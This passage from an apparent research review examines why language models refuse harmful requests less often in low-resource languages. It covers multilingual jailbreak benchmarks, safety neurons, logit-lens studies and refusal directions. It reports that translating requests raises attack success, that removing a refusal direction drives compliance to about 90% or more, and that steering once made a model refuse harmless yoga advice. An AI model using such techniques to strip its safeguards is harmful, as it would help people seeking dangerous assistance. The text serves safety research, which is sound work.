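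The Tongji group did separate invalid replies from unsafe ones, though it counted both as failures. After training with the better of two versions of the group's method, Qwen2.5-7B still gave unsafe replies to only 5.71% of MultiJail prompts in Swahili but invalid replies to 27.62%, for a total failure rate of 33.33%. With the same version, 6.67% of Qwen3-8B's replies were unsafe and 60.95% were invalid.

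These figures show that nonsense can make up most of the failures in Swahili, but they come from models that had received extra safety training, so they don't show how many of the failures in the LASA study were nonsense. The Tongji study also gives an example in which the original Qwen3-8B, reasoning in English, misinterpreted a question about selling a family member for sex as one about wedding payments. After the Tongji training, the model recognised the harm in its reasoning but still replied incoherently in Swahili.

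In that example, the original model didn't understand the request, so the question of refusing it never arose. The trained model understood the request but couldn't express a refusal. Neither case fits the usual account of mismatched generalization, in which a model understands a harmful request and gives competent help with it.

### What a successful repair leaves open

LASA's success shows that the middle layers contained enough information to identify many harmful Swahili requests, but not why the original model failed to use it. The model may never have linked this information to refusal, or the signal may have been too weak or have faded by the later layers. The classifier might also have learned a distinction from its harmful and harmless examples that the model itself never made. Comparing recognition with refusal inside the same model can help separate these possibilities, and later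 studies of this kind suggest that models often do recognise the harm.

The Tongji method also repaired refusals, without selecting a layer or adding a classifier, so the bottleneck looks less essential. The method uses the same model as teacher and student. The student receives a request in a language such as Bengali. The teacher receives the same request, its English version, and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali. Training brings the student's predictions closer to the teacher's.

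*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* reports training Llama-3-8B this way on English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali requests. In Swahili, which the training left out, failures on MultiJail fell from 69.52% to 4.13%, even with invalid replies counted as failures. KTO training on the same languages lowered them only to 43.81%. Refusal can therefore spread to a new language without being tied to the semantic bottleneck, at least in a model that knows the language moderately well. The English reasoning may explain the improvement, which also fits the idea that models handle other languages through English.

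Emoji are another test of whether refusals need to be tied to meaning. Yang and colleagues rewrote harmful requests with emoji and sorted the rewrites by how closely they kept the original meaning. If ordinary safety training is tied to the surface form of its training text, it should do badly on both the closer and the looser rewrites. The table shows attack success rates in percent.

| Emoji requests | Original model | Imitation | KTO | ORPO | LASA |
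|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the original meaning | 29 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Far from the original meaning | 33 | 10 | 15 | 4 | 11 |

ORPO did as well as LASA on the first kind of request and better on the second, despite learning only from text. Yang and colleagues say LASA had difficulty with the second kind because the harm is implicit, so a model has to work it out over several steps and the middle layer may not yet represent it. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why ORPO did better on them. Ordinary safety training can evidently extend well beyond the kind of text it uses, so its failure in Swahili needs a more specific explanation than dependence on surface form.

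### Larger and newer models

Wei and colleagues expected that scale alone wouldn't solve mismatched generalization and might make it worse, because larger models gain abilities that safety training doesn't cover. Recent results in other languages show no simple trend with size. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) tested translated harmful requests on a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters and measured attack success rates of 0.6% in Swahili and 0.2% in Spanish. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the rates were 10.5% and 0.5%. Size alone doesn't close the gap, but the Qwen result shows that a model much smaller than the leading closed ones can be safe in Swahili.

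Some newer models even refuse less in English than in low-resource languages. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran MultiJail on 61 configurations of closed models, each a model with particular settings for how randomly it chooses words, and collected ten replies to each prompt. The failure rate was highest in English for 22 configurations, including all 16 that used xAI's Grok models and all four that used DeepSeek's. Grok failed on 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali.

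Misunderstanding doesn't explain Grok's better results outside English. The Stanford University researchers found signs that Grok hadn't understood the prompt in only 2.2% of cases, and correcting for these changed its failure rates by less than one percentage point. Grok understood prompts in other languages and refused less in English. GPT models still tended to do worst in Swahili or Javanese, so the old pattern hasn't disappeared.

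Zhang and colleagues at Stanford also tried to separate a general difficulty with a language from difficulties with particular prompts. They model the probability that model *j* replies safely to prompt *i* in language *L* as

*P(safe) = σ(α<sub>i</sub>[(θ<sub>j</sub> + δ<sub>jL</sub>) − (β<sub>i</sub> + γ<sub>L</sub> + τ<sub>iL</sub>)])*

Here *θ* is the model's general level of safety, and *δ* adjusts it for the language. The term *β* is the prompt's difficulty in English, *γ* is the difficulty the language adds to every prompt, and *τ* is any extra difficulty of that prompt in that language. The factor *α* reflects how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

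The researchers also found substantial values of *τ*. If refusal simply failed to reach a language, most of the difference should appear in *δ* and *γ*, the two terms that apply to the whole language. The largest values of *τ* were concentrated in lower-resource languages and in categories of physical harm, such as theft and weapons. Overall translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in *τ*, though severe mistranslations caused some of the most extreme values. A model may therefore refuse reliably in Swahili on one subject but not another.

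The models' replies also varied more from one attempt to the next in low-resource languages than in English. A single test can therefore record a failure on a prompt the model would usually refuse, or miss a failure that occurs on other attempts. The LASA results give one rate per language, with no measure of this variation.

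## Does the model handle other languages through English?

Models trained mostly on English text pass through an English-like stage when they work in other languages. The evidence that refusal also depends on this stage is much weaker. Experiments show that refusal uses some of the same internal mechanisms across languages, but not that those mechanisms are centred on English.

Saying that a model "thinks in English" can mean that its middle layers decode to English words, that these layers only group inputs by meaning, as Yang and colleagues found at the semantic bottleneck, or that refusal depends on English, as the English-centric account holds. Only the last meaning would explain why models refuse less in Swahili, and the other two don't imply it. A model could group requests by meaning without favouring English, and even if its middle layers favour English words, it may not need them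 to refuse.

### Reading the middle layers as words

A model chooses its next token by comparing its last hidden state *h* with a stored list of numbers *u<sub>t</sub>* for each token *t* in its vocabulary. The probability of token *t* is

*p(t) = e<sup>u<sub>t</sub> · h</sup> / Σ<sub>k</sub> e<sup>u<sub>k</sub> · h</sup>*

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The logit lens, a method that an online writer known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same formula to the hidden state of an earlier layer. It shows which word the model would produce if it stopped there.

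In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) used the lens on Llama-2, whose training text was overwhelmingly English. A typical prompt, which contained no English, gave four French words with their Chinese translations, then the French word for "flower", and left the model to supply the Chinese. The researchers chose 139 Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English equivalents, so they could read the probability of both words at every layer.

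In the first half of the layers, neither word had a noticeable probability. The English word's probability then rose sharply, and the Chinese word's overtook it only near the end. The pattern was the same in models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and in a task where the model filled in a missing word. When the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, the probabilities of the Chinese and English words rose together, so the model doesn't always go through English first.

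Wendler and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 works with concepts rather than translating everything into English. They think these concepts lie closer to English words because the model saw so much English. They also measured how closely the hidden state lines up with the vocabulary as a whole, relative to how closely the tokens line up with one another. In the largest model, this figure was only about 20% in layers 41 to 70, where English dominated, and rose to 30% in the last ten layers, where Chinese dominated. Much of the middle-layer state therefore held information that the lens can't turn into words.

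Training doesn't prepare the middle layers to be read with the lens, so *The Latin Substrate* (2026) warns that the results can be poorly calibrated and aren't direct evidence of what causes the output. Some of the apparent English may also come from a shortage of whole-word tokens in other languages. All the chosen Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words and 13% of the Russian ones, and Chinese showed the weakest detour through English in the repetition task.

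### Disabling neurons and steering with English

*How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a model converts a request into English, solves the task in English while drawing on knowledge stored in several languages, and then writes the answer in the original language. The study tested this idea by intervening in the model. Its first author was an intern at DAMO Academy, and the other affiliations are the National University of Singapore, Nanyang Technological University and Hupan Lab.

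The researchers looked for neurons (single rows or columns of the model's weights) that mattered for every document in a sample of one language. Disabling these neurons, about 0.13% of the total, cut Vicuna's average summarisation score in four languages from 26.6 to 0.4. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen neurons made no difference.

They then disabled a language's neurons everywhere except in the middle layers' attention, the part of a layer that combines information from different tokens. Mistral-7B's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 26.3% to 18.3% outside English and stayed at about 46% in English. This fits the idea that the model needs extra processing to move other languages into and out of a common middle stage.

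Disabling the German neurons in the middle layers also hurt performance in English. Vicuna's accuracy on the same problems fell from 14.8% to 2.0% in German and from 20.4% to 3.6% in English. Zhao and colleagues take such results as evidence that the model relies on English. The results show that German and English share neurons, but a middle stage that isn't specific to any language would produce the same result.

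The researchers also used the results to choose the boundaries between stages, placing them where disabling neurons hurt reading comprehension most in Chinese and least in English. That makes a clean separation more likely, although German and Spanish, which weren't used to choose the boundaries, also lost more accuracy than English on this task.

Schut and colleagues provide better evidence for English in particular, because they compared it with other languages. They first had four models write 720 sentences each and used the logit lens to check whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in earlier layers. For Mandarin, it appeared for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B. Aya, which had the lowest share, has the most multilingual training of the four. The English equivalents were mostly nouns and verbs, and in Llama and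 Aya they rarely appeared for function words such as "the".

The lens results alone don't show that the English forms affect the output, so Schut and colleagues also steered the models. They computed a direction for a topic, such as animals, added it to the hidden states, and counted the attempt as a success if the model wrote a coherent sentence containing the target word. Directions computed from English text worked better than those computed from text in the language the model was writing in. If the middle layers favoured no language, the language of that text should have made little difference.

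This is the best evidence that English has a special role in these models. But making a model mention animals is different from making it refuse, and none of the four models was built in China.

### Models that learned from more Japanese or Chinese

The language a model uses in its middle layers seems to depend on the languages in its training text. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compared three models with 13 billion parameters on Japanese tasks: Llama-2; Swallow, which is Llama-2 with further training, mostly in Japanese; and LLM-jp, which was trained from the start on equal amounts of English and Japanese.

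| Model | English text | Japanese text | Main language of the middle layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 89.7% | 0.1% | English |
| Swallow (further training only) | 10% | 90% | English and Japanese |
| LLM-jp | 50% | 50% | Japanese |

A model can also have more than one central language. LLM-jp's middle layers favoured Japanese over English when the model had to produce Chinese, but favoured English when it had to produce French. Zhong and colleagues used Chinese and Japanese words written with different characters, so shared characters don't explain why the layers favoured Japanese.

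An appendix to the DAMO-linked study examines Chinese Llama, a Llama model with extensive further training in Chinese, and reports mainly Chinese, rather than English, in its middle layers for every language tested. It also reports that languages share few neurons in BLOOMZ, a model covering 46 languages, although the main text says that BLOOMZ resembles Mistral and Vicuna. If the appendix is right, a model can handle many languages with few shared neurons.

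Evidence on Qwen models is mixed. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) applied the logit lens to Qwen-3 and two models adapted to Japanese. Qwen-3 shifted to English earlier than the other two, but the researchers also saw many Chinese tokens in its layers. They couldn't count these reliably, because Chinese and Japanese share many characters.

*Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B do at least as well on school mathematics when they write out their reasoning in Chinese as when they do so in English. ELYZA-Shortcut, a model built on Qwen, averaged 69.8% across 11 languages when it reasoned in Chinese and 63.6% when it reasoned in English. A Llama-based version of Swallow did better in English, averaging 58.6% compared with 47.2% in Chinese. Written reasoning is not the same as hidden processing, but English clearly isn't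 the best language for every model to reason in.

*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) describes small classifiers trained on Qwen3-8B's hidden states to detect whether the model had encountered malicious instructions planted in the material it was reading. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a classifier trained on English scored 0.940 on Chinese, and one trained on Chinese scored 0.953 on English. Classifiers trained on Chinese transferred better than those trained on English in 31 of 36 layers. One wouldn't expect this if the model understood Chinese only through English, but detecting planted instructions is a different task from refusing harmful requests.

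By contrast, *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) reports signs of English-centred processing in R1-Qwen-32B, a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The model's hidden states were closer to its English ones for high-resource languages than for other languages. But the reported comparison uses only English as the reference, so it can't show whether the same languages were equally close to Chinese.

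Chinese developers may also have reasons to prioritise English. *Do Chinese models speak Chinese languages?* (2025) compared six Chinese-built and four Western open models on 21 language varieties. The Chinese-built models were better in Mandarin, but otherwise the two groups had very similar strengths and weaknesses. The researchers suggest that Chinese developers optimise for well-known benchmarks, which are mostly in English.

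The newest work supports an English default in at least some models. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), mainly a study of Google's Gemma 3, combines the lens with patching, or copying hidden states from one run into another to see which layers change the output. With both methods, English and the Latin script emerged from about layer 16, while Russian and Chinese characters stayed rare until layer 24. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) found that such patterns varied little with subject matter but could differ substantially between models. A result for Gemma or Llama may therefore not hold for Qwen.

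### Telling ChatGPT to think in English

Wang and colleagues at Tencent tried to make ChatGPT apply its English safety training to other languages by telling it to think in English and then reply in the original language. They tested this instruction on three of the 14 categories in their XSafety benchmark: insults, crime, and ethics and morality. The table shows unsafe rates in percent.

| Instruction | Chinese | Russian | Japanese | French | Average |
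|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2 | 13.0 | 23.7 | 15.4 | 16.8 |
| Think in English | 7.7 | 2.7 | 20.3 | 8.1 | 9.7 |

The average unsafe rate fell by 42%, but it fell by more than three-quarters in Russian and by only a seventh in Japanese. With 200 items in each category, the Japanese improvement amounts to about 20 replies out of 600.

If ChatGPT already processed every request through English, the instruction should have made little difference. But the automatic processing may be incomplete. In Schut and colleagues' tests, almost half of the Mandarin words that Llama produced showed no English form in earlier layers. A hidden state could also be close enough to English to carry the meaning of a request but not close enough to trigger a refusal.

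If ChatGPT first restated the request in English, the effect would be more direct. A model's output becomes part of its input, so ChatGPT would then be responding to English text, which its safety training covers best. Wang and colleagues show only final replies, so it isn't clear whether ChatGPT did this.

The instruction might also have worked for reasons unrelated to English. Wang and colleagues told ChatGPT that it was a helpful assistant and asked it to think before replying, either of which could have made it more careful. They didn't test the same instruction with Chinese as the language of thought, or with no language specified. The result counts against the idea that models already process everything through English, but it doesn't show that English caused the improvement.

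### The language of the request and of the reply

In *English as Defense Proxy* (2025), Zhang, Guo and colleagues at Peking University tested whether the language of the request or of the reply matters more. They gave MultiJail prompts to Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B, an early DeepSeek model, and varied the two languages separately by telling the model which language to answer in. The table shows attack success rates in percent, and "other" means the language being tested.

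| Request | Reply | Llama, all languages | Llama, low-resource | DeepSeek, all languages | DeepSeek, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other | Other | 7.50 | 18.79 | 20.35 | 28.04 |
| English | Other | 5.38 | 13.00 | 14.98 | 27.10 |
| Other | English | 1.68 | 2.89 | 5.54 | 4.05 |

These results fit poorly with the English-centric account, at least the version in which refusal depends on how well a request maps onto English representations. An English request needs no mapping, yet DeepSeek fulfilled 27.10% of English requests when it had to answer in a low-resource language, almost as many as when the request was in that language too. It fulfilled only 4.05% when the request was in a low-resource language and the reply was in English. Much of the weakness therefore seems to arise when the model has to produce a refusal in the low-resource language.

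English could still matter at that later stage. A model may have learned to refuse mainly by writing English phrases such as "I'm sorry", and an instruction to answer in Javanese makes those phrases unlikely. In that case, refusal would depend more on English wording than on understanding the request in English.

The comparison may be biased because Zhang and colleagues at Peking University counted only prompts for which the model used the requested language in all three conditions. If a model refused in English when told to answer in Swahili, they excluded that prompt, which could make Swahili replies look less safe than they were. The filter changed the sample enough that Llama's rate for low-resource requests with no added instruction was 18.79%, compared with 25.1% on the full test. The low rates for English replies could also include cases where the model misunderstood the request.

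The same study repeated the Tencent experiment in a stronger form, telling models to answer in English as well as think in it. Llama's average attack success rate fell from 10.9% to 3.1% and DeepSeek's from 22.4% to 9.3%. This test can't separate the benefit of thinking in English from the benefit of answering in it.

The group's method, E-Proxy, trains a model on harmful English requests that ask for an answer in another language, each paired with a fixed refusal in that language. The success rate of attacks written in those other languages fell to 0.22% for Llama and 0.92% for DeepSeek. The training requests were all in English, so the models must have represented requests in the other languages similarly enough for the refusals to carry over. But the training requests were also all harmful, so the models may have learned to refuse too broadly. The group checked usefulness with exam questions,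 not with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

Zhang and colleagues at Peking University also argue that English requests activate safety knowledge that translated requests don't. For low-resource languages, English prompts were about four times as likely as translated ones to put English refusal words among the model's 40 most likely next tokens. But English prompts make English words more likely in general, so this is weak evidence about refusal. The researchers didn't test Chinese as the proxy language, an obvious comparison for a DeepSeek model.

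### Safety neurons shared with English

Zhang and colleagues, from Nanjing University of Science and Technology and its partners, make the strongest claim about English in their study of shared safety neurons. They write that less-resourced languages have no safety mechanism of their own and rely strictly on neurons they share with English.

They selected the neurons by contrast. For each language, they estimated how much the model's internal output changed when each neuron was switched off, once for harmful requests with refusals and once for harmless requests with ordinary answers. They listed the neurons with the largest effects in each case, and then removed the harmless list from the harmful one. The remaining neurons, *M<sub>L</sub>*, are the safety neurons of language *L*. The shared safety neurons are those that also belong to the English set:

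*S<sub>L</sub> = M<sub>L</sub> ∩ M<sub>English</sub>*

To test whether these neurons cause refusals, the researchers disabled them and measured how many harmful requests the model then fulfilled. The table gives attack success rates on AdvBench-x, in percent. The rows for full sets average the results for English and six other languages, while the rows for shared sets leave English out.

| Model and neurons disabled | Before | After | Change in points | Change with random neurons |
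|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, each language's full set | 15.60 | 41.46 | +25.85 | −0.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, each language's full set | 30.22 | 66.98 | +36.76 | +1.32 |
| Qwen3-8B, set shared with English | 18.14 | 27.60 | +9.46 | +0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, set shared with English | 34.33 | 40.67 | +6.35 | +0.03 |

The selected neurons matter for refusal, since disabling random ones changed little. Results on MultiJail were similar, where disabling the shared sets led to rises of 11.85 points for Qwen and 5.66 for Llama. The shared neurons therefore contribute to refusal in other languages.

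The shared neurons don't appear to be indispensable for refusal outside English. Disabling them raised the share of requests Llama fulfilled from about 34% to about 41%, and the share Qwen fulfilled from 18% to 28%. If refusal relied strictly on these neurons, most of it should have disappeared. Zhang and colleagues at Nanjing call the effect comparable to that of disabling the full sets, but the published figures don't support this.

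The two sets of averages cover different languages, so comparing them directly would be unfair. But the reported totals are enough to calculate the minimum effect of the full sets in the six other languages. Llama fulfilled 5.57% of the English requests before the test. Even if it fulfilled all of them afterwards, its average for the other languages must have risen by at least 27 points to produce the reported total. The same calculation gives at least 13 points for Qwen. Both minimums are larger than the effect of the shared sets.

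Disabling fewer neurons should have a smaller effect, so this result doesn't show that the shared neurons are unimportant. The paper states that their effect is disproportionate to their number, but the experiment needs another control to establish that. Researchers could disable an equally large group of a language's safety neurons that English doesn't share. If the model then refused more often than it does with the shared neurons disabled, that would show that the shared neurons have a special role.

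The larger problem is that the method could only have found neurons shared with English. If a model had one group of safety neurons common to English, Chinese and Thai, the study would call it English-aligned because it lies in the overlap between Thai and English. But the same group would also lie in the overlap between Thai and Chinese, which the study didn't examine. Qwen3-8B would have been a good model for that comparison.

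The paper also reports that languages with fewer safety neurons, or fewer shared ones, have higher attack success rates. The first pattern is puzzling given how the paper describes selecting these neurons. Both lists are supposed to contain the top 3% of neurons in each layer, so they should be the same size. For Qwen3-8B, the lists overlap by 94.2% in English and 90.8% in Bengali, which would leave more safety neurons in Bengali than in English. The lists may have differed in size, but the paper doesn't explain how.

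### What the appendix and the training tests add

In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues respond to several objections, but they don't address the lack of a comparison with an anchor language other than English. To the objection that translated prompts might exaggerate the overlap, they reply that translation keeps the meaning constant and that translated requests activate the same neurons as English ones. This is evidence that languages share neurons, but it doesn't show which language is central. They explain why the shared set differs between languages by describing English as a hub to which each language connects by its own route, an idea they take from earlier research and don't test. They also decline to give a correlation between the number of safety neurons and attack success because, they say, the relationship isn't linear.

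In a further test, the researchers trained only the English safety neurons, using harmful requests with refusals in several languages, and compared this with two alternatives. The table shows attack success rates on MultiJail, in percent, averaged over English and six other languages.

| Neurons trained | Safety data | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 10.93 | 19.86 | 31.47 |
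| English safety neurons | English only | 23.49 | 21.72 | 10.98 |
| Random neurons | Several languages | 5.12 | 19.46 | 13.06 |
| English safety neurons | Several languages | 1.59 | 8.75 | 2.22 |

Training the English safety neurons worked better than training random ones in all three models, so the selection method evidently identifies useful neurons. But if other languages relied strictly on these neurons, training them on English should have made the models safer in those languages too. That happened only in Llama, and the same training made Gemma considerably less safe. For Gemma and Qwen, training random neurons on several languages worked better than training the English safety neurons on English alone.

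Refusals spread to languages left out of the training. With Bengali excluded, Llama's attack success rates in that language still fell from about 70% to 12.8% on one test and 15.2% on the other. The training data included English and several other languages, so the result doesn't show which of them led to the improvement.

English has a less exclusive role in the experiments that do compare anchor languages. In the Harbin group's MPO tests, Chinese worked better than English as the source of safe behaviour for Qwen2.5. Some studies make the same comparison inside the model by taking a refusal direction from one language and applying it in another.

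## Is the internal refusal signal English, or common to all languages?

Languages in which a model refuses reliably seem to share one refusal signal. Researchers can measure it in Chinese, German or Thai about as well as in English, so English doesn't appear to have a special role. But in several low-resource languages, the signal is weak or points in a different direction.

### How researchers estimate a refusal direction

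Researchers estimate a refusal direction in the same way as Aziz and colleagues estimate their harmfulness direction. For a language *L*, they subtract the average hidden state for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones:

*r<sub>L</sub> = m<sub>L</sub>(harmful) − m<sub>L</sub>(harmless)*

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used this method on 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They point out that the direction of the result shows how the two averages differ, and its length shows how far apart they are. When they added the direction to the hidden states of Google's Gemma 7B, the model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

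To compare the directions from two languages, researchers use cosine similarity:

*cos(a, b) = a · b / (|a| |b|)*

Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are parallel, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. It ignores length, so two languages can have parallel directions even if harmful and harmless requests are much further apart in one than in the other. The table shows a two-dimensional example with invented numbers.

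| Language | Harmless average | Harmful average | Difference | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | (0, 0) | (4, 3) | (4, 3) | 5 |
| Swahili | (3, −4) | (4.6, −2.8) | (1.6, 1.2) | 2 |

Both differences become (0.8, 0.6) when scaled to length one, so their cosine similarity is 1. The dot product of each average with this direction is its score. The harmless averages both score 0, while the harmful averages score 5 in English and 2 in Swahili. If the model refuses any request that scores above 3, it refuses the typical harmful request in English but answers the one in Swahili.

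Adding half of the English difference to the Swahili hidden states raises every Swahili score by 2.5. The harmful average rises to 4.5, enough for a refusal, while the harmless average stays below the threshold at 2.5. Adding the whole English difference raises both averages above the threshold, so the model refuses harmless requests too. A rise in refusals after researchers add a direction therefore doesn't show that the model tells harmful requests from harmless ones any better.

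### Directions from Chinese, German and Thai

Wang and colleagues at LMU Munich tested whether a direction estimated in one language controls refusal in others. Their machine-translated dataset, PolyRefuse, covers 14 languages, including Chinese, Arabic, Thai and Yoruba. They estimated each language's direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, then measured its effect on the 572 harmful test requests in each language.

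The English refusal direction should transfer to other languages if the English-centric hypothesis is true, but also if directions from different languages are interchangeable, as the universal hypothesis holds. Testing whether English has a special role therefore requires directions from other languages.

Removing the English refusal direction greatly increased compliance with harmful requests in every language, in Llama-3, Gemma-2 and the Chinese-built Qwen2.5 and Yi models. The researchers repeated the test with directions from Chinese, German and Thai on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Removing any one of the three raised compliance to nearly 90% or higher in the languages where the models normally refuse reliably. Directions from Japanese, Korean and Russian also transferred widely.

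The English refusal direction had no advantage in Yoruba either, the language in which all three models were least safe. Removing it raised Gemma's compliance with harmful requests in Yoruba from about 57% to 87%, while removing the Chinese, German or Thai direction raised it to over 90%.

Adding the English, German or Thai direction, by contrast, reduced compliance to nearly zero in most languages. Yoruba was again an exception. Gemma still complied with 28% of the harmful requests in Yoruba after the researchers added the English direction. The test used only harmful requests, so it doesn't show how often the models would also have refused harmless ones.

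These results are evidence against English being a special anchor for refusal. If English were special, the English direction should have controlled refusal in German or Thai better than the Chinese direction did. The results also support a shared mechanism. If each language had its own mechanism, removing a direction estimated from Thai requests would hardly affect refusals in German. The study of shared safety neurons didn't compare English with any other anchor.

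Other studies also point to a shared mechanism:

- Aziz and colleagues pooled requests from ten high-resource languages, including English. Removing the pooled direction reduced refusals in those languages more than removing the English one in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and about as much in Llama-3.1-8B. The pooled direction may have had an advantage because it came from the languages used in the test.
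- *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that a refusal direction transfers strongly from English to Chinese and from Chinese to English in LLaDA, a model trained mainly on English, Chinese and code.
- Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, found that models that lost their safety through fine-tuning on English data also lost it in Chinese and French.

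### What interchangeable directions leave open

The removal test can't detect small differences between directions, because compliance is above 90% whichever one the researchers remove, which leaves little room for any of them to do better. The English direction could still have a modest advantage.

The shared representations could still be English-like. If a model converts a Thai request into something close to its English equivalent before deciding whether to refuse, researchers who estimate a refusal direction from Thai requests would recover the English one, and it would work in every language. Wang and colleagues' results therefore weaken the claim that English is a better anchor than other languages, but they don't show that the mechanism is neutral between languages.

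Similar effects also don't prove that two directions are the same. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal within a model, such as refusing unsafe requests and refusing tasks the model can't do. The directions for these kinds of refusal differ, but steering with any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

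Wang and colleagues compared the refusal directions of different languages and found consistently high cosine similarity between them. In Llama-3.1-8B, the similarity peaked around layer 12, close to layer 14, where Yang and colleagues at Tsinghua located the semantic bottleneck. Refusal directions seem to be most alike near the layer where the model groups requests by meaning.

Wang and colleagues' selection of requests may have made the directions look more alike. Before estimating the direction for a language, they discarded harmful requests that the model showed little sign of refusing in that language. The parallel directions therefore describe requests on which refusal mostly worked, and may not describe those the model failed to refuse.

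### Does weak separation explain the remaining gap?

If languages share a refusal direction, something else must explain why models refuse less in some of them. Wang and colleagues attribute this to models separating harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English. They measured the separation with the silhouette score, the clustering measure that Yang and colleagues used to find the bottleneck. A higher score here means that harmful and harmless requests in one language are more distinct. The table compares the scores with each model's compliance rate before any intervention.

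| Language | Llama-3.1-8B score | Llama-3.1-8B compliance | Qwen2.5-7B score | Qwen2.5-7B compliance | Gemma-2-9B score | Gemma-2-9B compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.496 | 1.9% | 0.389 | 9.6% | 0.306 | 0.4% |
| German | 0.218 | 3.5% | 0.241 | 13.5% | 0.288 | 1.4% |
| Chinese | 0.227 | 11.9% | 0.196 | 14.9% | 0.283 | 3.1% |
| Thai | 0.241 | 10.0% | 0.214 | 21.0% | 0.276 | 4.5% |
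| Yoruba | 0.317 | 82.9% | 0.288 | 74.0% | 0.230 | 56.6% |

English has the highest score in all three models, as the explanation predicts. But the scores don't rank the other languages by safety. Yoruba has the second-highest score in both Llama and Qwen, yet in Llama it has by far the highest compliance rate. German has the lowest score in Llama but is nearly as safe as English there.

The explanation fits Gemma much better, and Gemma's scores rank these five languages in exactly the order it predicts. The fit is weaker when the researchers add Japanese, Korean and Russian. Korean then has the fourth-highest score of the eight languages but the second-highest compliance rate, at 7.9%.

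Wang and colleagues suggest that Yoruba's score is misleading because harmful requests in Yoruba form a compact group that still lies close to the harmless ones. The silhouette score depends on the ratios between distances within a language, so shrinking all of them by the same factor doesn't change it. In the two-dimensional example, the Swahili averages are two-fifths as far apart as the English ones. If individual Swahili requests were also scattered two-fifths as widely as the English ones, both languages would have the same silhouette score, even though the model would refuse the typical harmful request only in English.

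A better measure would be how far each harmful request lies along the refusal direction, compared with the point at which the model starts to refuse. Another experiment by Wang and colleagues supports this. Harmful requests that the models answered lay between the refused requests and the harmless ones. When the researchers shifted the hidden states of the answered requests towards those of the refused ones, the models refused at least 75% of the previously answered requests in each of six languages. The shift can restore refusal without making the groups any more compact. The six languages didn't include Yoruba, so the experiment doesn't explain the most serious failure.

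Some of the Yoruba replies counted as compliance may also not have helped with the harmful request. Wang and colleagues translated the replies into English and used an automatic classifier to label them as refusals or compliance, a method that can count a confused answer as compliance. PolyRefuse's Yoruba requests are also the least faithful translations among the 11 languages checked. When translated back into English, they scored 72 out of 100 for similarity to the originals, while the other ten languages scored between 82 and 91. Poor translation could account for part of Llama's 82.9%, but probably not for most of its difference from German.

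### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in PolyRefuse, so Wang and colleagues' results couldn't show whether its exceptions were typical of low-resource languages. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, and repeated the tests on Qwen2.5-14B. She concludes that how universal a refusal direction is depends on how safe the model already is in the language the direction was extracted from.

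The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the model complied with in each language. The first row gives the rates before any intervention, and the other rows give the rates after a direction was removed.

| Direction removed | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 24.7 | 87.9 | 92.0 |
| English | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97.7 | 99.1 |
| Belarusian | 93.2 | 95.5 | 89.5 | 96.5 |
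| Bashkir | 5.9 | 43.9 | 72.2 | 84.6 |
| Tajik | 33.2 | 71.9 | 88.6 | 92.0 |

The raw rates can mislead, because the model complied with most Bashkir and Tajik requests to begin with. A rate of 88.6% in Bashkir looks like a strong effect of the Tajik direction, but it is less than one point above the starting rate. Ivanova corrects for this with

*Δ = (c<sub>after</sub> − c<sub>before</sub>) / (1 − c<sub>before</sub>)*

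where *c* is the compliance rate as a fraction. Δ is 1 if every remaining refusal disappears and 0 if nothing changes.

The English direction had a large effect even in the least safe languages, with a Δ of about 0.8 in Bashkir and 0.9 in Tajik. The model's few refusals in these languages therefore seem to depend on the same direction as its English refusals. In English and Belarusian, the Belarusian direction worked nearly as well as the English one, but its Δ was only 0.13 in Bashkir.

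Ivanova concludes that the Bashkir and Tajik directions don't reliably change refusal in any language, including their own. This fits the Bashkir results but is too strong for Tajik. The Bashkir direction had almost no effect in English, and removing it made the model refuse more in Bashkir, when it should have refused less. Removing the Tajik direction raised compliance from 24.7% to 71.9% in Belarusian, a Δ of about 0.63, and from 4.9% to 33.2% in English. The Tajik estimate evidently captured part of the shared direction.

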